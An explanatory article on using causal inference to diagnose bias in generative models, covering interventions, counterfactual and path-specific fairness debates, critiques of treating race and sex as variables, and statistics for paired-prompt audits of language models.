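# Using Causal Inference to Find and Reduce the Causes of Bias in Generative Models

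## What causal inference adds to the study of bias

Generative models are computer programs that learn from a large collection of examples and then produce new text, images or other material in response to a request, called a prompt. They often write or draw different things for different social groups. For example, when a prompt doesn't specify gender, a language model will usually make a nurse a woman and a mechanic a man. Causal inference is the branch of statistics used to study what causes such a difference and how it would change if somebody altered one part of the system. This matters for reducing bias because the same difference can come from a word in the prompt, the training data or a later stage of training, and a fix aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing.

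A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A neural network takes in the prompt plus the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the program adds it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield a different story each time. Image generators work differently, but they also turn a prompt and some random noise into an output. A language model's probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge corpus. In post-training, developers then tune it on instructions, preferences between answers, or rewards.

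Most measurements of bias compare averages. One common method takes pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and counts how often the model assigns the higher probability to the stereotype. A score of 50% means the model favors neither. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored models this way on two standard collections, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Other researchers let the model write freely. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, write 19,200 short stories about workers in 15 occupations. They compared the stories about men and women on measures such as sentiment and variety. When the prompt didn't specify gender, they counted how often the character was female.

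Such methods measure disparities, which are differences in outputs between groups, whatever their cause. Calling a disparity a bias requires a further judgement that the difference is unwanted for the task at hand, and whoever makes that judgement should state it. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, compare their counts with US labour statistics, but treat those statistics as a reference point, not a target that models should match.

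### Three models with the same gap

Suppose a story-writing model gives a high salary to 60% of the men in its stories and 40% of the women. At least three quite different models would produce those figures.

In the direct model, the word for the character's sex acts on the salary and nothing else in the story matters.

In the employment model, sex affects what job the character gets. The model makes 80% of men full-time workers but only 40% of women. It gives a high salary to 70% of full-time workers and 20% of part-time workers, whatever their sex. As a result, 60% of men get a high salary (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%), compared with 40% of women (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%).

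In the age model, the word for sex has no effect on salary. Prompt writers happen to describe an older person in 80% of their prompts about men and 40% of those about women. The model gives a high salary to 70% of older characters and 20% of younger ones. The arithmetic is the same as before.

Counting salaries by sex can't distinguish the three models. Even recording the extra variable doesn't distinguish the employment model from the age model, because the two sets of records are identical except for the column headings "employment" and "age". The models differ in the direction of influence (sex changes employment, while sex and age merely appear together in the prompt), which a frequency table can't show.

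An experimenter who can rerun the model has an advantage because they can change only the word for the character's sex in each prompt and have the model write the story again. The table shows the gap between men and women, in percentage points, under this swap and two variants of it.

| Model | Gap in the records | Swap sex alone | Swap sex, employment fixed | Swap sex, age fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
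| Direct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Employment | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Age | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping only the sex in the prompt distinguishes the age model from the other two, because the age stays the same and the gap disappears. Writing the same employment status into both versions of the prompt then separates the direct model from the employment model. Fixing age is redundant when the swap changes one word, but it matters when the swap is looser. If an auditor replaces a typical prompt about a man with a typical prompt about a woman, the age model will show the 20-point gap again, since the ages change along with the sex. Matching the ages removes the gap. To confirm that age is the source, the auditor can keep sex fixed and change the age, which moves the rate by 50 points.

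Training a model to ignore the word for sex would close the direct model's gap but leave the age model unchanged. Whether the age model needs repair depends on whether age should affect salary in these stories. The employment model is harder to judge because part-time workers do earn less, but the model itself assigned the part-time jobs to the women. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) makes this the main difference from older work on fairness. A conventional prediction program fills in one missing value for real people whose jobs and ages are already known, whereas a generative model can produce all of the values, through mechanisms that may differ from those in the real world.

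### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. The direct model's graph is sex → salary, and the employment model's is sex → employment → salary. In the employment model, employment is a mediator, a variable on the causal path between the protected attribute (the group characteristic under study, here sex) and the outcome. A gap in outcomes can arise because the attribute affects the outcome through mediators, because it affects the outcome directly, or because of background variables that are merely correlated with the attribute.

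The age model has that last shape. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Strictly, the common cause here is the prompt writer's choice of whom to describe, which determines both sex and age, and age then affects the salary. Plečko, like much of the fairness literature, calls background variables such as age confounders. This makes little practical difference, because holding age fixed blocks the path either way. But a variable's role does depend on the graph. If the prompts gave no ages and the model made its men older, age would be a mediator.

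A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect, and selecting cases by its value makes those two variables correlate. For example, if an editor keeps only stories that are either well written or about the rich, all the badly written stories the editor keeps will be about the rich.

A structural causal model adds one equation per variable to the graph, giving the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. For the employment model two equations do most of the work. Let U and V be random numbers between 0 and 1, and let "man" and "full-time" stand for 1 when true and 0 when false:

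- the character works full-time if U < 0.4 + 0.4 × man;
- the salary is high if V < 0.2 + 0.5 × full-time.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X from outside the model by replacing its equation with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is then the probability of the outcome when somebody sets X to x, while P(Y | X = x) is its probability among cases that already have that value. The two probabilities are equal in the direct and employment models but differ in the age model. If half the prompts are about men, 60% of all prompts describe an older person, so P(high | do(man)) = 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. P(high | do(woman)) is also 50%, whereas the rates in the records are 60% for men and 40% for women.

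The hard part of applying causal inference to text is making an edit that counts as an intervention. In *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) require that the edit reliably set the intended variable, that it change nothing else that could affect the outcome, and that the compared versions be edited equally. Changing "James" to "Guadalupe" fails the second condition because it changes the suggested ethnicity as well as the sex.

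### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this notation, sorts causal questions into a ladder of three rungs. The first, association, covers questions such as whether high salaries go with being a man. The second, intervention, includes whether changing the sex in the prompts changes salaries overall. The third, counterfactuals, concerns single cases, such as whether a story that gave Anna a low salary would have given a high one had the character been a man. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language models. They argue that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next, and point out that a correlation is equally consistent with a direct cause and a confounder.

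Potential outcomes are another notation for the same ideas. For a given case u, Y_man(u) is the salary the character would have as a man and Y_woman(u) the salary as a woman. For people, we can observe only one of the two, which is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A model can be run again with the gender changed, but the rerun draws new random numbers, so it is unclear whether it is still the same case.

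Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual for a language model must reuse the randomness behind the original output. Chatzi and colleagues hold that it must, so they store the state of the random number generator and replay it after editing the text. They had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. The new story diverged from the original after a few words when the model used new random numbers, and later when it reused the old ones. It still reached a different ending in the replayed version, so even a name had some effect. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that replaying the randomness is unnecessary. On this view, sampling is truly random, so the original output carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced,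 and rerunning the model on the changed prompt gives the counterfactual. Reusing the randomness adds a preference for outputs close to the original, which helps for some purposes and hinders others.

In the salary example, Anna's chance of a high salary as a man depends on whether we keep her random number or draw a new one. Suppose the direct model gives a woman a high salary if the number is below 0.4, and a man if it is below 0.6. Anna's salary was low, so her number was at least 0.4. If we keep that number and make her a man, the salary is high only if the number is between 0.4 and 0.6, a chance of one in three. If we draw a new number, the chance is 60%. (For a choice between two outcomes, the sampler that Chatzi and colleagues use is equivalent to this threshold rule.) Both approaches give the same average effect of 20 percentage points, so the dispute hardly matters for an audit of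 how a model treats men and women in general, though it would matter a good deal to Anna if she were a real applicant with a complaint.

Rerunning can also reveal an effect that a comparison of medians would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, generate fictional census records for 114 people with an income. The men and women had the same median income. When they changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The effect was moderate and the sample was small.

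### Four places where a cause may lie

Suppose the swap test shows that the word "woman" in a prompt lowers the salaries in a generative model's output. The test has then found a cause in the input, which is the easiest place to test. As Beckers notes, the prompt is a root variable, meaning that nothing else in the causal model affects it, so editing it already counts as an intervention. But the test doesn't explain why the generative model responds to the word that way.

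Training data is one possible cause of bias. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewriting History* by editing documents and repeating part of the pretraining of the language model OLMo 2. They picked professions for which the model matched pronouns to people more accurately when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. When they swapped the gendered pronouns in documents that mention those professions, the difference in accuracy shrank. They define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change in the data, which doesn't require the data property to be the only cause or the behaviour to disappear.

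Researchers can also look for the causes of bias inside the network, in the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and output. Activation patching replaces some of these numbers with their values from another run and measures the change in output. Yahia and colleagues scrambled the word that names the group, then restored the original internal state at one position and layer at a time to see which restorations brought the stereotyped preference back. Observing the states without changing them would not be enough. As Joshi and colleagues explain, a layer's activity may predict a behaviour because something earlier in the network drives both, which is a form of confounding.

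Two studies of post-training measured different quantities on different models, and found effects of different sizes. Yahia and colleagues measured preferences between two sentences that name the group. Using over 780 saved training snapshots, they found that stereotyped preferences appear very early in pretraining and that post-training changes them little. Gadhia and colleagues measured which gender a model gives a character when the prompt does not state it, and found a large shift. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the pretrained model after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second, and 3.14 times after the third. (Odds 3.14 times as high turn an even chance into about 76%.) Stereotypes persisted in these stories too, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women. Post-training seems to have made female characters more likely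 across occupations while leaving the order of occupations largely intact.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping instruction data between models. They finetuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, mostly errors of judgement such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This is evidence that pretraining has the larger influence, but the base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, also differ in size and design, so some of the effect attributed to pretraining may come from those differences.

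Finding a cause in one of these places does not rule out causes in the others, and the causes often form a single chain. The documents shape the network's weights, the weights determine how internal states respond to the word "woman", and those states determine the salary. Patching the state and editing the documents could then each remove the same 20 points, so adding the two effects together would count those points twice.

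### What an experimenter can reach

Language models are easier to experiment on than most subjects of causal study. A model keeps no memory between queries unless the software around it supplies one, so an auditor can ask the same question a thousand times with one word changed, without earlier trials affecting later ones. Researchers with access to the weights can also overwrite any internal state. If they have the saved checkpoints, the state of the training algorithm and the data in its original order, they can rerun training from an earlier point with different documents, which is impossible with a person's upbringing.

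Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even from exact reruns of the same stretch of training, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work over many processors, so they ran each condition several times. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of one small model that differed only in their random seed. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. If a data edit moved the appearance score by ten points in a single run, that would therefore be weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

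Open training data may not reveal the cause of a bias either. Gadhia and colleagues looked for the source of the extra women in the roughly 2.1 million examples used in OLMo 3's first stage of post-training. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the chosen occupations leaned male. Neither count explains the shift, and its cause is still unknown.

The developers of the most popular commercial models don't release the weights or the training data, so outsiders can't patch a state, replay the sampler's noise or retrain on edited documents. They can still edit prompts, and according to Beckers that is enough to answer counterfactual questions about the input. A careful audit can establish that the word "woman" lowers salaries in such a model's stories, but only the developer can test whether the corpus or the later tuning caused that response.

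## Stating the causal question and drawing the graph

The question "Is the model biased?" is too vague to test with an experiment. To make it testable, an auditor has to specify an attribute, an outcome, a population of prompts, what stays the same while the attribute changes, and what result would count as unbiased. For a language model that scores résumés, a complete question might be "Across applications for warehouse jobs in the United States, does the average score change when the name at the top is changed from one common among White Americans to one common among Black Americans, and every other word stays the same?"

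Changing any part of the question can change the answer. A model that scores two groups equally may still describe one more warmly in a summary for the hiring manager. The population of prompts matters too. If an auditor writes some résumés and assigns names to them at random, education won't differ between the groups on average. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) instead built 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary with race and sex roughly as they do among real workers. A screener that ignores names and rewards experience would show no gap on the résumés with random names and perhaps a large one on the realistic résumés.

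### Compared with what

The comparison is usually the hardest part to settle. Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women, but only 80% of the nurses in a model's stories are. The model favors men compared with the country's actual workforce, but favors women compared with an equal split between the sexes. A publisher of children's careers books might choose a target between the two, such as 70%. More data won't settle which comparison to use, because the disagreement is about what the stories are for.

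Matching the real population isn't necessarily neutral, because real figures can have discrimination built into them. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighborhoods with more police have more arrests, so a program that matched the records perfectly would reproduce the pattern of policing. *Mind the Gap* (2024) compares predictions with reality only along causal paths that somebody has already judged acceptable. Along those paths, the attribute should change the prediction by as much as it changes the real outcome. For example, if men's longer experience makes them 3 points better at a job, a screener may score them 3 points higher for that experience, but not 6.

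### The standard fairness model

To say which paths are acceptable, an auditor needs a graph. Drawing every arrow between every pair of variables is a lot of work and often impossible, so Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, proposed a template called the standard fairness model. The auditor only has to sort the variables into four groups:

- X, the protected attribute, such as the applicant's race;
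- Z, background variables that X does not affect but that may be correlated with it, such as age;
- W, mediators that X may affect, such as education and work experience;
- Y, the outcome, here the screener's score.

The template has arrows from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A dashed line with two heads joins X and Z, meaning that they may share an unmeasured cause. The three sources of a gap described in the previous section correspond to three kinds of path:

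- X → Y, the direct effect;
- X → W → Y, the indirect effect;
- X ⇠⇢ Z → Y, with or without a detour through W, the spurious effect.

An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so the template's assumptions are in the arrows it leaves out. One assumption is that X doesn't affect Z, and another is that no unmeasured variable affects both W and Y. The variables within a group can be in any causal order, so there is no need to decide whether education affects experience or the reverse.

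Leaving a variable out of Z can hide an effect completely. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) describe a hypothetical employer who hires 6.0% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.2% of those without one. Conviction is the protected attribute here because some US states forbid employers to discriminate on this ground. The employer prefers men and people without convictions, but 99% of the men and only 1% of the women have convictions, so the two preferences nearly cancel when gender is left out of Z. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of the convicted applicants and 12.5% of the others.

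### Where the address goes

Yu and colleagues use the same template for résumé screeners but split the mediators into two groups, a distinction they took from American employment law. Education and years of experience count as qualifications, while name and address count as proxies, which reveal group membership but indicate little about ability.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, is the basis for two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating somebody differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than another. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows a gap in outcomes, often using the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is a warning sign. The employer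 can then argue business necessity, meaning that the gap comes from criteria the job requires. In Plečko and Bareinboim's causal reading, disparate treatment concerns the direct effect, and disparate impact concerns any part of the indirect and spurious effects that business necessity doesn't excuse.

With this translation, the verdict depends on how the auditor sorts the variables. For example, a hypothetical screener might score White applicants 10 points higher than Black applicants on average, with 4 points of the gap coming through education and experience, 6 through address, and none directly from race.

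| Role given to address | Gap through qualifications | Gap through address | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, in W | 4 | 6 | 6 points have no defense |
| Qualification, in W | 10, including address | counted at left | The whole gap has a defense |
| Background, in Z | 4 | 6, as a spurious effect | Race did not cause the 6 points; they still need an excuse |

An address may well be a qualification for a plumber who must reach emergencies within twenty minutes, but it's hard to see why it would be for an accountant who works from home. Researchers also disagree about where address belongs in the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of Z, whereas Yu and colleagues treat address as something that race affects, though they accept that other assignments are possible. The second choice seems safer in a country with a history of segregated housing, and Kusner and colleagues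 also draw an arrow from race to neighborhood in their crime example. An auditor who picks an assignment after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict, so it makes sense to fix the assignment beforehand or report the verdict under each.

### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned the causal view into a test that applies to individuals. They call a predictor counterfactually fair if its output for each person has the same distribution as it would have had with a different protected attribute. Let Ŷ be the output, U the person's unobserved background, and v everything observed about them apart from X. The condition is

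P(Ŷ_x(U) = y | X = x, V = v) = P(Ŷ_x′(U) = y | X = x, V = v)

for every output y and every other value x′ of the attribute. Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. First infer from the person's record what U probably is, then set X to x′, and finally work out everything downstream of X with U unchanged. Because this covers every path from X, a woman who has less experience because she is a woman must get the score she would have had with the experience of her male counterpart.

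Hiding the attribute from the program doesn't achieve this. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so a price based on color alone overcharges them. The insurer can make the price fair by also using race in a linear formula, which subtracts the part of the preference that goes with race and leaves the part that indicates aggression.

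A simpler way to satisfy the condition is to use only variables that the attribute doesn't affect, but most datasets have few of them. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 people to predict law students' first-year grades, and they thought race and sex affected every score they had. So they estimated a background variable instead, and the typical prediction error rose from 0.873 to between 0.918 and 0.929, depending on the assumptions.

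Many people would say that counterfactual fairness removes too much. At Berkeley in the 1970s, men had a higher overall admission rate than women, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Counterfactual fairness would require the university to make up for the effect of this difference in department choice. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard that effect as fair. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the attribute differed only along the unfair paths.

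Nabi and Shpitser had already defined discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths, and they insist that the choice of paths depends on the case. A fitness test on which men do better may be a reasonable requirement for construction work, but not for accounting. For the résumé screener, this means allowing the path through experience and blocking the path through the name. The criterion doesn't specify which paths to allow, so two auditors who disagree about whether to allow the path through address will also disagree about whether the screener is fair.

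### Whether equal averages would do as well

Demographic parity is a much simpler criterion, requiring outputs to have the same distribution in every group, so the total variation (the plain difference between group averages) must be zero. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal version adds almost nothing. If a fair prediction depends only on U, and U is independent of the protected attribute X, the predictions must have the same distribution in each group. Conversely, they argue that any predictor satisfying parity is counterfactually fair if its output is defined as the person's U, because changing X then does not change U.

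Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity only in the simplest graphs, and that parity doesn't imply counterfactual fairness even there. For example, the age model from the previous section is counterfactually fair because sex has no effect on salary, but its records still show a gap of 20 points because the men in the prompts are older.

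Silva illustrates the other point with bell curves. In this example, test scores follow one bell curve among women and another among men, and a predictor reports how many standard deviations each applicant is above the average for their own sex. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Suppose a woman scores one standard deviation above the women's average. Where she would have stood among the men, had she been a man, depends on the correlation ρ between the scores people would get as women and as men. If ρ is 1, she would be one standard deviation above the men's average and her prediction would not change. If ρ is 0.5, her expected position is only half a standard deviation above the men's average. Nobody can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man.

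Silva's argument is stronger. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they let themselves build whatever causal model they need, but a criterion that any such model can satisfy doesn't test anything. Their experiments are more useful as a warning about practice, because two simple parity methods beat three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. However, Silva also objects to the main experiment.

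With a text generator, an auditor can at least run the prompt for both sexes. But Chatzi and colleagues disagree with Beckers about how to treat randomness, and their disagreement is partly about ρ. Replaying the sampler's random numbers makes the two outputs dependent, while drawing new ones makes them independent given the prompts.

### A fair policy that everybody likes less

A different objection, from Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, is that causal criteria can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that knows only each applicant's race and test score. One group has had fewer educational opportunities, so its members are less well prepared on average and score lower. The decision-makers all want more graduates, and some also want more diversity. Under counterfactual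 fairness, the best they can do is hold a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance. They would all prefer a policy with a separate cutoff score for each group, because it could both produce more graduates and admit more of the disadvantaged group.

The reason is that an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Some applicant has the highest chance of admission, and fairness requires that chance to equal the average over all the scores the applicant might have had in the other group. If the applicant could have had any score, the average can be that high only if every member of the other group has that same chance. Repeating the argument for the remaining applicants shows that everyone must have an equal chance. If the college also knows each applicant's age, and race doesn't affect age, it may admit people by age but still not by test score.

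Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for most of the causal criteria they study. For almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies the criterion is worse than some other policy for every decision-maker of this kind. The lottery result requires stronger conditions. If belonging to the other group would shift everybody's score by the same amount, the college can use two cutoffs that differ by that amount. This is Silva's case of ρ = 1, so the lottery result depends on the same correlation that nobody can measure. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform shift would be rare in practice.

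The proof also assumes that decision-makers care only about graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself may accept fewer graduates and less diversity to get it. The proof is about allocating a limited number of places, so it applies directly to ranking résumés. It is much less relevant to writing stories, because making one fictional nurse a man doesn't deprive anyone of a job.

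### Whether race and sex are separate switches

All of these criteria depend on what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong way to detect discrimination. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an act and judges it, as "cruel" does. To apply the concept, we need an account of what racial categories consist of in a particular society and a moral view of what fair treatment is, given those categories, and we can't get either by changing the value of a variable.

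Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu apply this argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They compare sex with religion. Certain beliefs and practices make somebody a Catholic, so it would be odd to call them effects of a separate thing, the person's Catholicism. They argue that expectations about careers and subjects are likewise part of what sex is in our society. A graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats the two as separable, and intervening on the department assumes that "sex" would mean the same thing afterwards. Path-specific criteria don't obviously escape the problem because, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, they still change race at the top of a diagram and trace the effects down.

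Kasirzadeh and Smart argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that before we can say how a program would have treated somebody of another race, we have to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. If a Black applicant from Chicago had been White, would she have grown up on the same street and gone to the same school? The answer affects her résumé, and therefore her score.

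Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could carry out all of them together. Other replies try to specify more exactly what an experimenter changes. Weinberger (2023) discusses two of them in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* and then proposes a third.

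Greiner and Rubin (2011) treat the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause, so the intervention is on the decision-maker rather than the applicant. Weinberger objects that the researcher must then specify who decides and when they first perceive the applicant's race, which is difficult with a hiring committee. This is less of a problem with a language model, because the auditor knows exactly which program received which text. A prompt study like this can show that a cue changed a model's output, but not why Black and White applicants have different qualifications, because the current screener didn't cause those differences.

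Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle of components that researchers can change separately. An auditor could vary an applicant's dialect in one experiment and neighborhood in another, then report which changes the score. The conclusions would be about dialect and neighborhood, and adding the two effects together wouldn't give the effect of race, because the components may interact and any list of them is incomplete.

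Weinberger himself proposes that such experiments manipulate a signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), for example, sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or White names and found that the names affected callback rates. The study is interesting because names carry information about race. This is formally odd, since assigning names at random breaks the link between an applicant's race and name, but the result is informative only because employers assume that the link exists. Unlike the other two replies, this account lets a name swap support a claim about racial discrimination. But the auditor must show that the name is a reliable signal of race in that setting and that the change in output isn't due to something else the name suggests.

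Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, doubt that anyone can separate race from those other things. A prosecutor who reads a file might take the suspect to be Black. If that perception partly consists of beliefs about the suspect's class and criminal record, a study that holds those beliefs fixed removes part of the effect it was meant to measure. Researchers who hold them fixed anyway often rely on an unstated moral view about which differences justify different treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still see a point in empirical tests, but they want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

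Their objection is to what auditors infer from a prompt study, not to its basic result. If a model's average score falls when one name replaces another over enough trials, then the swap lowered the score. Calling this "the effect of race", and then calling that effect "discrimination", are two further steps, and each needs an argument that the experiment doesn't provide.

### What a name carries

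Names are the most common cue in studies of this kind, and they rarely indicate just one thing. When Yu and colleagues generated names for their résumés, they drew first names by sex and age, and surnames by race. Someone called Ethel is probably female and probably old. If an auditor replaces "Jayden" with "Ethel" and the score falls, the cause could be a preference for men or for the young. A surname such as Nguyen may also suggest that the applicant was born abroad or needs a work permit, even though many people with that name are native citizens. In a causal graph, the name has an arrow to each suggested trait, and each of these may have an arrow to the score. Swapping the name changes all the suggested traits at once, so it measures their combined effect.

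Class is harder to deal with because it is closely tied to ancestry in many countries. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, studied this with Chilean surnames. Elite surnames are also rarer than most, so a model might react to the rarity and not to the status. The study therefore included ten elite surnames, ten common ones, and ten that are rare but have no particular status. For each surname, eight language models divided 100 points of probability among universities or schools of different prestige. All eight gave prestigious institutions more points for the elite surnames than for the rare ones with no particular status, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. These associations don't necessarily affect the models' decisions, and in this study they mostly didn't.

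Auditors can reduce these problems by using several names for each group and balancing them for age, class and rarity. But balancing changes the question. Comparing Black and White names that suggest the same class tests whether a screener treats applicants differently by race within a class. It would miss a screener that penalizes only names that suggest an applicant is both Black and poor. An auditor worried about those applicants should leave the class signal in and describe the result as the effect of the names, not of race alone.

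## Testing for an effect with paired prompts

A paired-prompt audit gives a model two inputs that differ only in a cue to group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the outputs. Economists have long tested employers this way, but the experiment is much cheaper with language models. Young and Matthews (2026) collected 58,080 answers for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* and paid commercial services less than $15, though some of the answers came from models on their own computer. At that price an auditor can collect enough answers to look for gaps of a single percentage point, but a mistake in the audit can also produce a gap that small.

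### Building the pairs

The auditor starts with base profiles that contain no sign of group membership. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used twelve profiles in each of three domains: résumés for hiring, credit files for lending and emergency cases for medical triage. They put each of 40 names on every profile, which made 480 named profiles per domain. The names included five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Because every name appears on every profile, no group has better qualifications than another. Using several names per group helps the auditor notice when a single name gets unusual results.

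The next choice is the form of the answer. A single word or number is easy to score, but it leaves out what the model would have written in a longer answer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real US job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They showed the model one profile at a time.

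The auditor also has to decide how to handle the sampler's randomness. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the sampler is, to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the noise, though Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Instability Floors* that a hosted model could still give different answers to the same prompt. The deployed system also may not use a temperature of zero. Young and Matthews kept the temperature at 0.7, asked each question several times and, where the service allowed it, used the same random seed for both versions of a pair. Sharing a seed made the two answers more alike in about half of the model configurations and made no difference in the others.

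### Counting flips and counting directions

An obvious statistic is the flip rate, or how often the decision changes when the name changes. But models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent (a model that works through a case in several steps) ten times on each of 16 invented patients without changing the prompt. The decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

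It would be a mistake to call a model fair because its flip rate is no higher than its floor. Suppose the model recommends intensive care with probability p for one group and q for the other. Two independent answers, one for each group, differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average of the two groups' floors, so the effect of group membership adds only its square to the flip rate. If p is 50% and q is 60%, the floors are 50% and 48%, and the flip rate is 50%. The ten-point difference in treatment raises the flip rate just one point above the average floor of 49%. An auditor who measured the floor only for the group with p = 50% would see no excess.

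McNemar's test avoids this problem by using the direction of each flip. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White name gets a callback, and c the number in which only the Black name does. If race makes no difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

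For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs that favored the White name and 443 that favored the Black name. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 185.6, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

Results for two other models in the same audit show why direction matters. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but those pairs split almost evenly between the two directions (1,382 to 1,421), so the statistic is only 0.5. Gemma-4-31B made different decisions in just 547 pairs, but they split 193 to 354, which gives a statistic of 46.8. By flip rate, GPT-oss-120b would look more biased. The signed test can also miss bias, because a model that favors women for nursing jobs and men for building jobs could have an overall gap of zero. Testing each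 occupation separately would reveal this.

### How small a gap the audit can find

If an audit finds no effect, its report should include the smallest effect it could reliably have detected. A common rule is that a test will detect an effect 80% of the time if the effect is at least 2.8 times its standard error. GPT-3.5-turbo made different decisions in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, an audit with 200 pairs could reliably detect a gap of about 4.8 points or more, so it would probably miss the real gap of 2.12 points. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 1,000 independent pairs.

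Four pairs written for the same job are likely to get similar decisions, so they shouldn't be treated as independent. Gao and colleagues therefore treated each posting as a cluster. They drew 6,006 postings at random with replacement, kept all the pairs for each posting together, recomputed the gap, and repeated this 2,000 times. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

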